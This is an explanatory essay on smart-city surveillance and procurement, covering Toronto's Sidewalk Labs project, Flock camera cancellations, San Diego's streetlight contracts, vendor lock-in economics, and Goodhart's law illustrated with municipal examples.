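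Ann Cavoukian, Ontario's former privacy commissioner, was advising Sidewalk Labs. She had helped develop "privacy by design", the principle that engineers should build privacy into a system from the start, for example by having each sensor remove identities as soon as it collects data. Sidewalk Labs promised to do this itself but would not guarantee that other companies in the district would. Cavoukian thought the rule had to cover everyone, and she resigned. News of her resignation came out on October 21, six days after the press reported the plan.

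In December 2018 Ontario's auditor general criticized the original deal between Waterfront Toronto and Sidewalk Labs. She found that Waterfront Toronto had chosen its partner too hastily and without properly consulting the governments, and that it had been in frequent contact with Sidewalk Labs before issuing its request for proposals. Waterfront Toronto replied that it had shared information with other bidders too. The auditor also found that Ontario had no policies to guide such a smart city.

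Opponents launched the #BlockSidewalk campaign in February 2019, and in April the Canadian Civil Liberties Association sued the governments behind the project. The association argued that people could not give informed consent in public places, that nobody could be sure the data would stay anonymous, and that no legislature had given Waterfront Toronto the power to make privacy rules.

The company's 1,500-page master plan, released in June, proposed a district of 77 hectares (190 acres), about sixteen times the size of Quayside. It included a new headquarters for Google's Canadian business and called for 40% of the housing to be affordable or middle-income. Brian Beamish, then the provincial privacy commissioner, wrote that the city needed a clearer role and that Ontario needed to modernize its laws.

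By the end of October, Sidewalk Labs had scaled its plan back to the original twelve acres. It also dropped the Urban Data Trust and promised to follow existing law and store the data in Canada. Waterfront Toronto's board voted to continue. Opponents had won major concessions, but the project now depended on the privacy laws whose gaps the trust was meant to fill. The city's own rules for digital infrastructure were not due until late 2021. On May 7, 2020, weeks before the board was to make its final decision, Sidewalk Labs withdrew.

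### Why Sidewalk Labs left

Sidewalk Labs blamed its withdrawal on unprecedented economic uncertainty. That explanation is credible, since the company was about to invest in offices and apartments two months into a pandemic. #BlockSidewalk and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association credited public resistance and called the withdrawal "a victory for privacy and democracy".

Goodman and Powles published their article before the withdrawal, so it explains the distrust better than it explains the withdrawal. They argue that the most important parts of the project, including who would own the infrastructure and control the data, were kept secret for eighteen months. They also warn that a company that builds a neighborhood's digital platform can end up setting rules for everyone who uses it.

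Botero Arcila (2025) agrees that fears of surveillance drove the politics, but thinks the Toronto project failed, "and perhaps had to fail", because the law could not support it. Privacy law was not designed for sensors throughout a district. Waterfront Toronto had neither the expertise nor the democratic authority to fill the gap, and the city could support the project without taking responsibility for it.

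The company's statement is weak evidence, because a firm driven out by protests would probably also have preferred to blame the pandemic. Its financial forecasts would be much better evidence. If the forecast for February 2020 showed a profit on twelve acres and the one for April showed a loss, that would strongly support the economic explanation. If the February forecast already showed a loss, the more likely cause would be the reduction in October, when the company lost about 94% of the land in its master plan, and that would support the activists' explanation.

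Organized opposition grew after the partners released the fuller agreement in July 2018, which is some evidence that secrecy doesn't fully explain it. But early secrecy may have destroyed trust that later openness couldn't restore. A similar project with just as much private control, but a public contract from the first day, would help separate the effects of secrecy and private control, the two parts of Goodman and Powles's argument.

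Weak law, Botero Arcila's explanation, can't be enough to make a project fail. She writes that Toronto's arrangements were not unusual, and plenty of smart-city projects have gone ahead under laws just as weak. Weak law could explain why reassurance didn't work, because no public body could show that it would enforce the company's promise to respect privacy. Researchers could test this by comparing projects with similar sensors in places with strong and weak laws, to see whether opposition fades where the law is stronger.

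Sidewalk Labs probably lost most of its land because of distrust, and the pandemic then made the remainder less attractive. This explanation fits the dates better than any single cause, though the company's internal figures could disprove it. Waterfront Toronto chose new developers for Quayside in 2022, so the site still had commercial value for a more ordinary project.

### License plate cameras in American cities

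Flock Safety's cameras can show how people react to a system they have lived with, unlike the Toronto project, which Sidewalk Labs left before it built anything. Flock, a company based in Atlanta, sells cameras that photograph passing cars and software that reads their license plates. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Flock has contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies. Police can also search data from other participating communities, which makes the cameras more useful for finding stolen cars that have left the city but also lets more outsiders see where local people drive.

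The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that opposes warrantless use of the cameras, lists 284 cancellations and nonrenewals by local governments between the start of 2025 and October 22, 2026. Nearly all the recent ones involve Flock. The list counts the city of Newburgh, New York, twice, so the true total is slightly lower. The list leaves out places that only paused their cameras or switched suppliers.

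Secure Justice, another opponent of surveillance, keeps a different count, the *Flock Termination Tracker*, which covers only Flock but includes suspensions. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) gives the group's total as 214 cities and counties since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026. Flock told reporters that new city contracts had outnumbered nonrenewals by about ten to one in 2026, but it did not disclose how many it had signed. Cancellations are rising fast, but even 284 would be less than 6% of 5,000 customers.

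Examples from the Institute for Justice, Lee's *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (2026), and The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026) show that places gave varied reasons.

| Place | Decision | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mountain View, California | Ended its contract in February 2026 | Federal agencies had searched its data without authorization |
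| Fitchburg, Wisconsin | Will not renew for 2027 and wants another supplier | Too little control over data sharing |
| Los Angeles | Police said in July 2026 that they would not renew; talks continued in September | Contract terms on who owns the data |
| Rowan County, North Carolina | Ended its contract in October 2026 | Better uses for the money |
| Richmond, Virginia | Will not renew in July 2027 | Less useful now that other governments have left |
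| Dunwoody, Georgia | Renewed after negotiating safeguards | Shoplifting and other crime in its commercial district |

Mountain View is a clear case of function creep. Under the camera program its police chief designed, city policy forbade searches from outside California and searches for immigration enforcement. An audit found that the software, which controlled who could search, had not enforced those limits. Lee points to network settings such as "National Lookup", which cities may not fully understand. The city shut off all 30 cameras, and days later the council voted unanimously to end the contract.

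According to Fortune (2026), Santa Cruz's council voted to end its contract for eight cameras despite extra safeguards, including filters to block searches related to immigration. Dunwoody's council twice delayed its vote over security, privacy and Flock employees' access to private cameras, then approved the renewal after negotiating more protection. Both are examples of collective authorization, and neither result shows that the other council was wrong. Dunwoody's mayor said that shoplifting had closed stores and eliminated hundreds of jobs in the city, so her council had more to lose by removing the cameras.

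The 284 cancellations also weren't all independent decisions about privacy. Among the 30 entries for October 2026, roughly a dozen cite residents' objections or public trust. Others mention cost, misuse elsewhere or doubts about who can see the data, and several give no reason. Maries County in Missouri canceled after Flock's representatives missed a meeting. Richmond's reason suggests that cancellations can spread, since each one leaves the remaining police agencies with fewer cameras to search.

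In late August, Texas stopped its agencies from paying for Flock cameras, and Florida barred plate readers from state highways. Some towns then gave up their cameras because they had lost funding or permission to use the roadside. In November, San Diego's council voted to remove its plate readers and smart streetlights amid concerns about privacy and police abuse (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026, *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*).

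### Whether people object to being sensed

Cities seem to object to surveillance in public space for different reasons. The mayor of Fitchburg said that her city "is not against the technology" but objects to how Flock shares data. Other cities seem to object to the cameras themselves. Englewood, Colorado, ended its Flock contract and also turned down a rival's cameras, and Albany, California, rejected plate readers from Motorola. The Institute for Justice's list leaves out cities that switched suppliers, so it can't show how common each attitude is.

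A poll published in February 2019 found that 55% of Toronto residents supported Sidewalk Labs' project, 17% opposed it and 29% had no opinion. The poll (which Botero Arcila dates to May) came out before the lawsuit and the master plan, so opinion may have changed after people learned more. Supporters may have wanted the housing and merely tolerated the sensors. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that most Torontonians rejected sensing outright. They also show that a determined minority can cause trouble for a popular project, especially if most supporters don't care very much.

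Surveys that vary who is watching, and why, are more informative. In 2019 the Pew Research Center asked American adults about facial recognition, which most people would consider more intrusive than a plate reader. 59% thought it acceptable for police to use it to look for security threats in public places, while 15% thought it acceptable for advertisers to use it to see how people respond to public displays. The technology was the same in both questions, so many people's answers depended on who was using it and for what purpose.

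Pew's comparison of police and advertisers changes both the operator and the purpose. A conjoint survey can separate their effects by showing each person several imaginary plans that randomly vary the operator, the purpose and how long the data are kept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people accept 60% of the plans run by a city and 35% of those run by a company. Because the other details were assigned at random, the operator accounts for a difference of 25 percentage points on average. If people objected to sensing itself, they would reject nearly every plan, whatever its details.

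Such averages can hide the views of the people with the most at stake. In the same Pew survey, 61% of white adults but only 43% of Black adults trusted the police to use facial recognition responsibly. A plan that suits the average respondent could therefore still lack the trust of the people police stop most often. The answers also predate the Flock disputes, and people may react differently to a real camera outside their home than to a hypothetical one.

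### Footage that nobody would have watched

Most of these privacy arrangements date from a time when people had to watch the footage themselves. A city with 1,000 cameras produces 24,000 hours of footage a day. Watching it all live, with one person per screen, would take 3,000 people working eight-hour shifts. No city would pay for that, so most footage went unwatched unless someone reported a crime, and people kept some privacy even where the law did not protect it.

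AI removes much of that protection. Examining one image per second from every camera means processing 86.4 million images a day. At a hypothetical price of a thousandth of a cent per image, this would cost $864 a day. TechSpot quotes Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology as saying that police can already search Flock's cameras for keywords and people. He also says that the US Border Patrol uses AI to scan plate data for driving patterns and pulls over drivers it flags as suspicious.

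A council that approved a camera ten years ago was in practice approving a device whose footage people would rarely watch. A software update can add automatic analysis of everyone the camera records, without a new purchase or contract that would bring the matter back to the council. Police can also search last month's recordings for something nobody had thought to look for at the time. Approving only the equipment is therefore no longer enough. An approval would also have to specify what the operator may use the footage to find out, such as how many cyclists passed but not who attended a demonstration, and how soon the operator must delete it.

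Better AI would answer some of the objections. In Los Angeles, an inspector general's audit alleged that police had investigated 161 car owners in two months because Flock had wrongly flagged their cars as stolen. Such errors are common in searches for rare events, even when the software is good. Suppose a system examines a million car trips a day, ten of them by smugglers. It flags nine of the ten, but also flags 0.1% of the innocent trips, or about 1,000, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged drivers is a smuggler. If a more capable system wrongly flags only 0.001% of innocent trips, there are about ten false alarms a day, and nearly half of the flagged drivers are smugglers. But the system still records every trip, and greater accuracy makes the worry about surveillance worse because it gives the operator a fuller picture of where everyone went.

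The same technology can protect privacy. A camera with a good enough model inside it could send only an alert that a child has fallen onto the tracks, so that no one sees the images. Software could also check every search of a plate database the same day, which might have caught the unauthorized searches in Mountain View much sooner. But Mountain View already had written rules, and the supplier's system did not apply them. An automated check would do better only if the city controlled it and could see the full record of searches.

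## Dependence on a single supplier

Mountain View depended on Flock's software to enforce the city's own rules, but it could still leave. Leaving is harder when a supplier's devices hang from every streetlight, or when its software processes permits and no employee remembers how to process them by hand. The supplier can then raise its price or neglect the service without losing the customer. A government that hands its services to AI could become dependent on its supplier in the same way.

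### The price of leaving

A buyer is locked in when leaving its supplier would cost more than it can bear. A city that renews a contract may be locked in, or it may like the service enough to stay even if switching were free. A high renewal rate is therefore weak evidence that customers are happy.

The one-time cost of moving to another supplier is the switching cost, *S*. Suppose the current supplier charges *p*₁ a year, a rival offers the same service for *p*₂, and the city would use the rival's system for *T* years. Staying costs *p*₁*T* and leaving costs *p*₂*T* + *S*, so a city that looks only at money stays as long as

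*p*₁ − *p*₂ < *S* / *T*

If switching costs $10 million and the city would use the new system for five years, the current supplier can charge up to $2 million a year more than its rival before the city saves money by switching. If the city plans to scrap the network in two years, that limit rises to $5 million a year, because it would have less time to recover the switching cost.

The same calculation can include satisfaction. A city that thinks its current supplier's service is worth $1 million a year more than the rival's would pay up to $3 million extra to keep it, $1 million for quality and $2 million because of lock-in.

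The rule works only if the city can pay the $10 million cost of leaving upfront. If the current supplier charges $2.5 million a year too much, leaving saves $12.5 million over five years, for a net gain of $2.5 million. But those savings arrive gradually, so a city with only $4 million to spare at the start has to stay.

Lock-in doesn't always leave the buyer worse off overall. Companies competing for the original contract know that the winner can later charge up to $2 million a year extra, so they may offer up to $10 million in discounts to win it. A city that awards a sole-source contract, without inviting rival bids, can be just as locked in later, but its supplier faces no competition that would push it to offer that discount.

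### What makes leaving expensive

Closed data formats raise the cost of switching suppliers because a city may have to pay to convert ten years of traffic counts that only one company's software can read. Sensors that work only with their maker's platform raise it further, since the city has to replace both together. The loss of staff skills is easier to overlook. A city that has outsourced its signal timing for a decade may have nobody left who can judge a rival's offer, let alone run the signals during a changeover.

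A long loan adds to the cost of switching only if leaving the supplier triggers a penalty or early repayment. Otherwise, a city that owes $1 million a year on its equipment owes it whether it keeps the equipment or scraps it, so the debt cancels out of the rule's comparison. The loan can still discourage the city from switching, because the money isn't available for a replacement and officials may be reluctant to admit that they are paying for something they have switched off.

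### San Diego's first streetlights

Starting in 2017, San Diego installed 3,200 streetlights with cameras and other sensors, according to Wray's *Three years after deactivation, smart streetlights are back in San Diego* (2023). The $30 million project was supposed to cut energy costs and provide data for managing traffic and parking. According to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by a group that campaigned against the cameras, the police took well over a year to realize that the lights contained cameras. They began using the footage to solve crimes in 2018, a clear case of function creep.

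General Electric (GE) offered San Diego a loan of $30.2 million, on the promise that energy savings would cover the cost. Voice of San Diego, a local news site, reported in 2023 that the city had drawn $19.9 million of it, including $11.8 million for the cameras. The new lights saved energy, but not enough to offset the cost of the project, and about a third of the cameras didn't work properly. The project combined efficient lamps, which had a fairly predictable return, with a camera network that had no comparable way to pay for itself.

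In mid-2020 Voice of San Diego cited an internal memo describing cost overruns, lax supervision and a lack of trained staff. In May the electronics maker Ubicquia had already bought the technology from GE Current, the lighting business that had supplied it, so San Diego had to renegotiate with a company it hadn't chosen. To avoid more charges, the city asked Ubicquia to shut the system down during the talks. Ubicquia offered to keep the footage available to the police for free, and the mayor accepted.

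The traffic data therefore stopped at the end of June while the police kept their access to the cameras, which reversed the purpose the council had approved. In September 2020, after protests over privacy, the mayor ordered the cameras and sensors off until the city had rules for them. In *San Diego's AI Battlefield Heats Up*, Abramsky reports two politicians' claim that Ubicquia at first refused to turn the cameras off. Abramsky dates the episode to 2022, two years later than other accounts do, so the claim needs better support. If it is true, the city needed its supplier's cooperation even to stop the service.

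San Diego will keep paying about $1 million a year until July 2032, nearly twelve years after it switched the cameras off. The debt greatly reduced the savings from switching them off, though it did not prevent the city from doing so.

### A second contract with Ubicquia

By 2023, San Diego's old sensors could not be restarted because maintenance had stopped. The city would have needed new equipment from any company, so staying with Ubicquia can't have saved it much. But it chose Ubicquia again, without competitive bidding.

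Lara (2023), in *The San Diego Police Department's Response to the Privacy Advisory Board's Questions*, wrote that Ubicquia could put video and license plate recognition on one platform and that the police had "extensively reviewed" other vendors and their prices. The City of San Diego's *Smart Streetlight, Automated License Plate Recognition Contract Moves Forward to City Council* (2023) added that buying the two technologies together was cheaper than buying them separately. That may be true, but neither statement included the competing prices, and there were no rival bids to check it against. San Diego seems to have returned to Ubicquia more because nobody required it to compare offers than because leaving was expensive.

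The contract between the City of San Diego and Ubicquia, signed in September 2023, covered 500 units for five years. Ubicquia supplied the cameras, and Flock, its subcontractor, supplied the plate readers and the software for searching the data. The city paid $1.5 million to start and $4,025 per unit per year, which comes to

$1.5 million + 5 × 500 × $4,025 = $11.56 million

This was just under the contract's limit of $11.66 million. Several terms gave Ubicquia considerable control over the system. It owned the units, and the city could not move or alter them itself. The city owned the footage but accessed it through a website, and would lose that access when the contract ended. The city also agreed not to copy the software or try to recover its source code. According to Lara's answers, Ubicquia also ran the cloud storage and managed the encryption keys.

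The terms for leaving were much better for the city. Its surveillance ordinance required the council to approve the technology every year, and if the council refused, the city could end the contract at any time. Ubicquia then had 90 days to remove its units at no charge. The city also had no large archive to convert, because Ubicquia had to delete video after 13 days and plate images after 30 unless the police had saved them for a case.

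| | First network | Second network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | About 3,200 lights | 500 units |
| Main purpose when approved | Energy savings, traffic and parking data | Police investigations |
| How the city paid | A $19.9 million loan | $1.5 million, then about $2 million a year |
| Who owned the cameras | The city | Ubicquia |
| Cost after shutdown | About $1 million a year until 2032 | Free removal, though yearly fees are generally non-refundable |

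Renting the equipment made the second network easier to leave, but the city had nothing to keep using once it left.

### All or nothing

The council approved both technologies for another year on December 9, 2025. The next day, council leaders LaCava and Lee (2025), in *Status of the Agreement between the City of San Diego and Ubicquia*, asked the police to request information from other plate-reader companies. Both had voted to keep the system but were worried about the safety of the data Flock held. Their memo was not a council decision, and requesting information would not commit the city to buying anything.

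Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the police signed a new agreement with Flock that same month for Nova, a platform that combines dispatch calls, police records, video and other evidence. The first year was free, and each later year would cost $230,000. By the rule above, Flock could recover the price of the free year over the next five years by charging $46,000 a year more than a rival, as long as leaving Nova would cost the police at least $230,000. A cost that high is plausible for a system that connects so many records. The police said they never activated Nova and no longer planned to, so the city avoided this extra dependence.

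Some of the city's expertise had also moved to the supplier. A police captain who helped select Flock joined the company about three months after retiring in April 2025, according to Axios' *San Diego leaders push police to seek alternatives to Flock for surveillance* (2025). He broke no city rules, and there was no evidence of a quid pro quo. But losing one of the few people who know a contract well weakens a city's position in the next negotiation.

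The greater obstacle was that the plate readers and streetlight cameras came as a package. *Split City Council Votes to Keep Surveillance Camera Network* (Figueroa, 2025) points out that turning off the readers would save nothing if the cameras stayed on. The council also could not drop Flock from the contract and keep Ubicquia. In November 2026, after learning that the police had used the readers to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim in an internal investigation, the council voted 7–0 to stop using them. *San Diego shuts off all ALPR, Smart Streetlight cameras* (Balc, 2026) reports that the council then rejected the streetlight cameras as well, by 5–2. The two members who dissented on the second vote had just voted against the readers, so they may well have preferred a system with cameras alone.

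Los Angeles was less dependent on a single supplier. *San Diego could become largest city to shut off all ALPR cameras* (Balc, 2026) reports that when the Los Angeles police announced in July 2026 that they would stop working with Flock, the company was one of several suppliers and ran only 138 of the city's license plate readers. The city could therefore drop Flock and still read license plates. Using several suppliers costs more in training and administration, but it lets a city drop one company and keep using the technology.

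San Diego left quickly once the council voted to. The vote was on a Monday, and by noon on Tuesday all but two police administrators had lost access. By Friday Flock had disconnected its services, and the police said Ubicquia would remove the cameras at no cost. This was partly because San Diego bought no replacement, so it had little more to pay. Moving to another supplier would have cost more, but perhaps not a great deal. If a rival had charged the same $1.5 million to install 500 units, installation would have cost $300,000 a year over five years, or about 15% of Ubicquia's yearly fee. Training and negotiations would have added to this, but the second network was far from the extreme lock-in that critics of smart cities often describe.

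### When the supplier leaves

A city can also lose a supplier it wanted to keep. Cisco launched its city platform, Kinetic for Cities, in 2017. In late 2020 it decided to stop selling the platform and eventually end support. Cisco remained a large company and kept selling network equipment, so a supplier's size doesn't guarantee that it will keep a particular product.

In December 2021, Google took over most of Sidewalk Labs' products and continued some of them, and Sidewalk Labs largely ceased to exist as a separate company. Toronto lost nothing, because Sidewalk Labs had abandoned its waterfront project there 19 months earlier. If the company had been building the district then, the city would have had to find out which of Sidewalk Labs' promises Google meant to keep.

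A supplier's departure is worse for the city when switching costs are high, because the city has to pay them at a time the supplier chooses. Suppose a product has a 5% chance of being discontinued in any given year. The chance that this happens within ten years is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If switching costs $10 million, the city's expected loss is about $4 million, even if the supplier never overcharges it. The 5% is only an illustration, but few software products last for decades, as a streetlight can.

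Cities can protect themselves with an escrow agreement, under which a third party holds a copy of the source code and releases it if the supplier stops supporting the product. In the past this protection was often weak because a city that received half a million lines of unfamiliar code had nobody who could maintain them. AI could make escrow much more useful by helping cities maintain the code.

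### Whether AI makes leaving cheaper

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), by the engineer Jarred Sumner, describes rewriting Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in the programming language Rust. One engineer supervising Claude, Anthropic's AI model, converted about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and had an interest in a good result, but the code is public, so others can inspect it.

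If AI makes it cheaper to rewrite the software, switching suppliers costs less. Suppose new software and its links to other city systems account for $3 million of the $10 million in the earlier example, and AI cuts this to $500,000. The total falls to $7.5 million, and the most the current supplier can overcharge falls from $2 million to $1.5 million a year. The city may benefit without rewriting anything, because a supplier that knows its customer can leave more cheaply has a reason to lower its price.

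Sumner had advantages that a city would often lack. He created Bun and had all of its source code, as well as a large set of automated tests that could show when the new version behaved differently. San Diego had agreed not to copy Ubicquia's software or extract its code. The city could have asked an AI system to write a replacement from a description of what the software did, but the replacement probably would not have worked with the cameras. Lara explained to the privacy board that remote access to the cameras required a key that only Ubicquia managed, and that the factory had disabled the physical port. These are sensible defenses against hackers, but they also block the customer's access.

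An AI system can often work out an unfamiliar file format if the city has the file, but it can't convert records that are stored on a supplier's server and that the city can see only through a website. It also can't cancel a five-year contract or physically replace a sensor. And suppliers can use the same coding agents to connect more of a city's departments to their own platforms, which would again make it harder for the city to switch suppliers.

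AI could also make the loss of staff skill worse. A city that uses consultants to time its traffic signals can usually hire others. But if an AI system has handled every building permit for five years, few people anywhere may have done the work recently, and the city needs some of them to judge whether a replacement is any good.

Replacing the AI model itself may be fairly easy, because most models accept instructions in ordinary language. A city could give a rival model 10,000 old permit applications and compare its decisions with the current model's. If the decisions matched in 98% of cases, staff would have 200 left to examine. At half an hour each, that would take 100 hours and cost far less than a new sensor network. But the city can run this test only if it has kept the applications and decisions itself and still employs people who know what the right decisions were.

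Only a few companies make the most capable models, so a city can overpay even if it isn't locked in to one of them. The cost of switching limits how much more one supplier can charge than its rivals, but not how much they all charge. If three companies all charge $20 million for a service that costs them $12 million to provide, a city that can switch among them for free still pays $8 million too much. Models that anyone can download and run offer some protection, because no supplier can withdraw a copy the city already has, and the cost of running one sets a rough ceiling on what the city should pay for similar performance. This protection is weaker if the downloadable models are much less capable, or if the city has nobody who can run them.

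### Open standards and the EU Data Act

An open standard is a published format or method of communication that any company may use. In the United States, a family of standards called NTCIP lets one company's central traffic software send commands to another company's signal controllers. A city can then replace the software and keep the controllers. Suppliers often add functions that the standard doesn't cover. A city that comes to rely on those functions is partly locked in again, so it has to check which functions it uses as well as what the supplier advertises.

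The next table breaks down the $10 million from the earlier example. All figures are invented and in millions of dollars. The last column applies if the old sensors work with the new software.

| Part of the switching cost | Without AI | AI rewrites the software | AI and open standards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New sensors and controllers | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Software and links to other systems | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
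| Retrieving and converting data | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Retraining staff | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| New tender and running both systems for a time | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 10.0 | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Largest extra charge per year, over five years | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.64 |

In this example, open standards help more than AI does because hardware is the largest expense. AI could help more with a service that is entirely software, such as permit processing. A city can get either benefit only if the original contract allows it, and the city has the most bargaining power before it signs.

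The European Union has made some of these protections compulsory. Its Data Act, most of which has applied since September 12, 2025, gives customers of cloud services the right to move to another provider or to their own computers. A provider can require at most two months' notice. It then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if that isn't technically feasible, and the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. Providers may charge no more than the move costs them until January 12, 2027, and nothing after that.

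The act also gives a business or public body that owns or rents a connected device a right to the data the device produces and to share that data with another company. Under such a rule, a city renting streetlight sensors could ask for the readings in a usable form and give them to a rival supplier. The right covers readings such as a count of cars, but not the conclusions a supplier draws from them, such as a traffic forecast.

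These rules mainly reduce the cost of retrieving data. They don't cover the cost of new sensors or retraining, and providers can still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. They are also weaker for services built mostly to one customer's specifications, as many city platforms are. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing them further for custom-made services under older contracts.

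Many AI services that cities use over the internet probably count as cloud services under the act. A city that left one could take its own records, including the material it had submitted and the answers it had received, but not the model, which belongs to the provider. The city would need those records to test a replacement on its old permit applications.

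## When a measure replaces the goal

When a city tests a replacement AI system on old permit applications, the easiest way to score it is by the share of its decisions that match the old system's. The city's goal is correct decisions, but the replacement would also score higher by repeating the old system's mistakes.

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal people care about. Governments need proxies because they can't measure goals like good health directly, but a proxy can become less reliable once officials base decisions on it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a pattern in the data tends to break down once someone relies on it "for control purposes". According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it. Most people now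 know Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Metric fixation is the habit of judging or steering a service by its numbers even when they don't reflect the goal. An office can have this habit even where Goodhart's law doesn't apply, if its number was a poor measure from the start.

A measure can mislead because it is noisy, because it leaves out something people value, or because people game it. A more powerful optimizer affects these problems differently.

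### A noisy measure

Suppose a city scores its clinics with a patient survey. Each clinic has a true quality *V*, expressed as a distance from the average, so *V* has a mean of zero. Its score *m* is *V* plus some noise. If both are normally distributed and the noise is independent of *V*, the expected true quality of a clinic with score *m* is

E[*V* | *m*] = *m* × var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(noise))

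Suppose var(*V*) is 100, and the noise has a variance of 300 at a small clinic, where few patients fill in the survey, and 25 at a large one. A small clinic that scores 20 then has an expected quality of 5, and a large clinic that scores 12 has an expected quality of 9.6. A mayor who rewards the top score would pick the small clinic, which is probably the worse of the two. The city can correct this mistake with the formula if it knows roughly how noisy each score is, so *Embedded Agency* treats this as the easiest form of the problem to solve.

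If the noise is normal and equally large everywhere, the clinic with the highest score also has the highest expected quality. The mayor is still right to choose it, but will probably be disappointed, because its quality is likely to be lower than its score suggests.

Rare, enormous errors in a measure are more dangerous than normally distributed ones. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a measure equal to the goal plus an error. Goodhart's law is very weak when the errors are normally distributed. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the top scores, a higher score goes with a worse result.

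Suppose one plan in 1,000 gets an absurdly high score because of a data error. An official who compares ten plans has about a 1% chance of encountering such a plan, and will usually pick a good plan. Software that compares 10,000 plans has a more than 99.99% chance of encountering at least one, and will rank one of them first.

### A junction with pedestrians

Even a perfectly accurate measure can leave something out. Suppose 900 cars and 600 pedestrians pass through a junction every hour, and engineers retime the lights to favor the cars.

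| | Number per hour | Average wait before | Average wait after | Total before (person-seconds) | Total after (person-seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cars, one person each | 900 | 30 seconds | 22 seconds | 27,000 | 19,800 |
| Pedestrians | 600 | 25 seconds | 45 seconds | 15,000 | 27,000 |
| Everyone | | | | 42,000 | 46,800 |

The city's dashboard shows a 27% cut in delay, but it covers only cars. Total waiting has risen by 11%. Leaving out pedestrians is an easy mistake because the wire coils in the road detect only cars, and the gains that engineers have measured from adaptive signals are mostly for vehicles.

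Some cars carry more than one person. If cars carry *p* people on average, the retiming saves car users 7,200*p* person-seconds of waiting an hour and adds 12,000 to pedestrians' waiting. Total waiting therefore rises with one person per car, but falls once the average exceeds 1.67.

This still assumes that a second is worth the same to everyone. If a pedestrian's second counts *w* times as much as a car user's, the retiming is an improvement only when

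*p* > 1.67 × *w*

With 1.2 people per car, a council would have to value a pedestrian's second at less than 0.72 of a car user's to approve the change. An engineer can find *p* by counting at the junction, but no sensor can find *w*, because it is a value judgment. A dashboard that leaves pedestrians out has in effect set *w* to zero. Some people would set it above one, because pedestrians stand in the rain and include most of the children. Others might set it below one, because a delivery driver's lost time costs somebody money.

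Adding pedestrians to the dashboard helps, but the total can then improve because people give up walking and no longer wait. Suppose the longer wait drives away 200 of the 600 pedestrians. Total waiting is now 19,800 + 400 × 45 = 37,800 person-seconds, lower than before the retiming.

### Gaming, and the other forms of Goodhart's law

In the early 2000s the British government told English ambulance services to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood showed in 2006 that some services' recorded times had a sharp spike at eight minutes, a pattern that traffic doesn't produce. Some crews may have hurried when they were close to the limit, but inspectors also found that some services had altered their records.

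David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant drew up the usual classification of such failures in 2018. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes their four forms, and the table adds municipal examples.

| Form | How the measure and the goal come apart | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | The measure differs from the goal by some noise | The small clinic with the lucky score |
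| Extremal | A relationship that holds in the normal range breaks down beyond it | Shorter stops speed up a bus until passengers can't get on |
| Causal | The measure moves with the goal but doesn't cause it | Good service brings fewer complaints, so a city closes its complaints line |
| Adversarial | People manipulate the measure for their own ends | An ambulance service records nine minutes as eight |

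Omitted values don't have their own row because leaving out a value is a flaw in the choice of measure, and it exists before anyone optimizes. A measure with this flaw can appear in an annual report for years without doing much harm, then do a lot of harm once someone tries to raise the number.

### New York's fire stations

New York in the 1970s is a much-debated case of a city managing by a proxy. Fire alarms rose from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while the number of fire companies (the crews of an engine or ladder truck) hardly changed. The city set up an institute with the RAND Corporation, which until then had mainly done military research, and the institute's analysts modeled where the companies should be. Green and Kolesar (2004), in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*, call response time the "key proxy" for the fire department's performance. Kolesar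 worked on the project, so the paper is partly an insider's account.

The analysts knew that response time was a stand-in for deaths and damage. In 1975 they explained that they presumed quicker responses would reduce both, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown" (quoted in Thomson, 2012, in the trade magazine *Fire Engineering*).

Much of the analysis rested on a simple rule. Average travel distance in a district is roughly

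distance = *k* × √(area / available companies)

where *k* is a constant. Closing one of sixteen companies in a district lengthens the average trip by about 3%, while closing one of four lengthens it by about 15%. By this measure, it costs least to close a company where companies are packed most closely. But as Thomson points out, the city had packed them closely where there were the most fires, so the districts with the quickest responses were also the ones with the heaviest losses.

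In an invented example, a busy district has 100 serious fires a year and a three-minute response time, and a quiet one has 10 fires and a five-minute response time. Closing a fire company in the busy district adds half a minute per fire, or 50 minutes over the year, while closing one in the quiet district adds a minute and a half per fire, or 15 minutes. A city that protects its slowest district will close the company in the busy one, which adds 35 more minutes of total delay each year than closing the other.

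The RAND team was less crude than this, because it compared response times among districts with the same hazard rating. One member, Kenneth Rider, also built a model that let managers set how far to favor a low citywide average over equal response times, so they could see that they were making a choice.

In November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 fire companies and permanently moved seven others, according to *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*. During the budget crisis that followed, the mayor's office asked for more closings, and the fire department used the models to look for closings that would do the least harm. Green and Kolesar report that by 1978 the department had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded ten of the companies.

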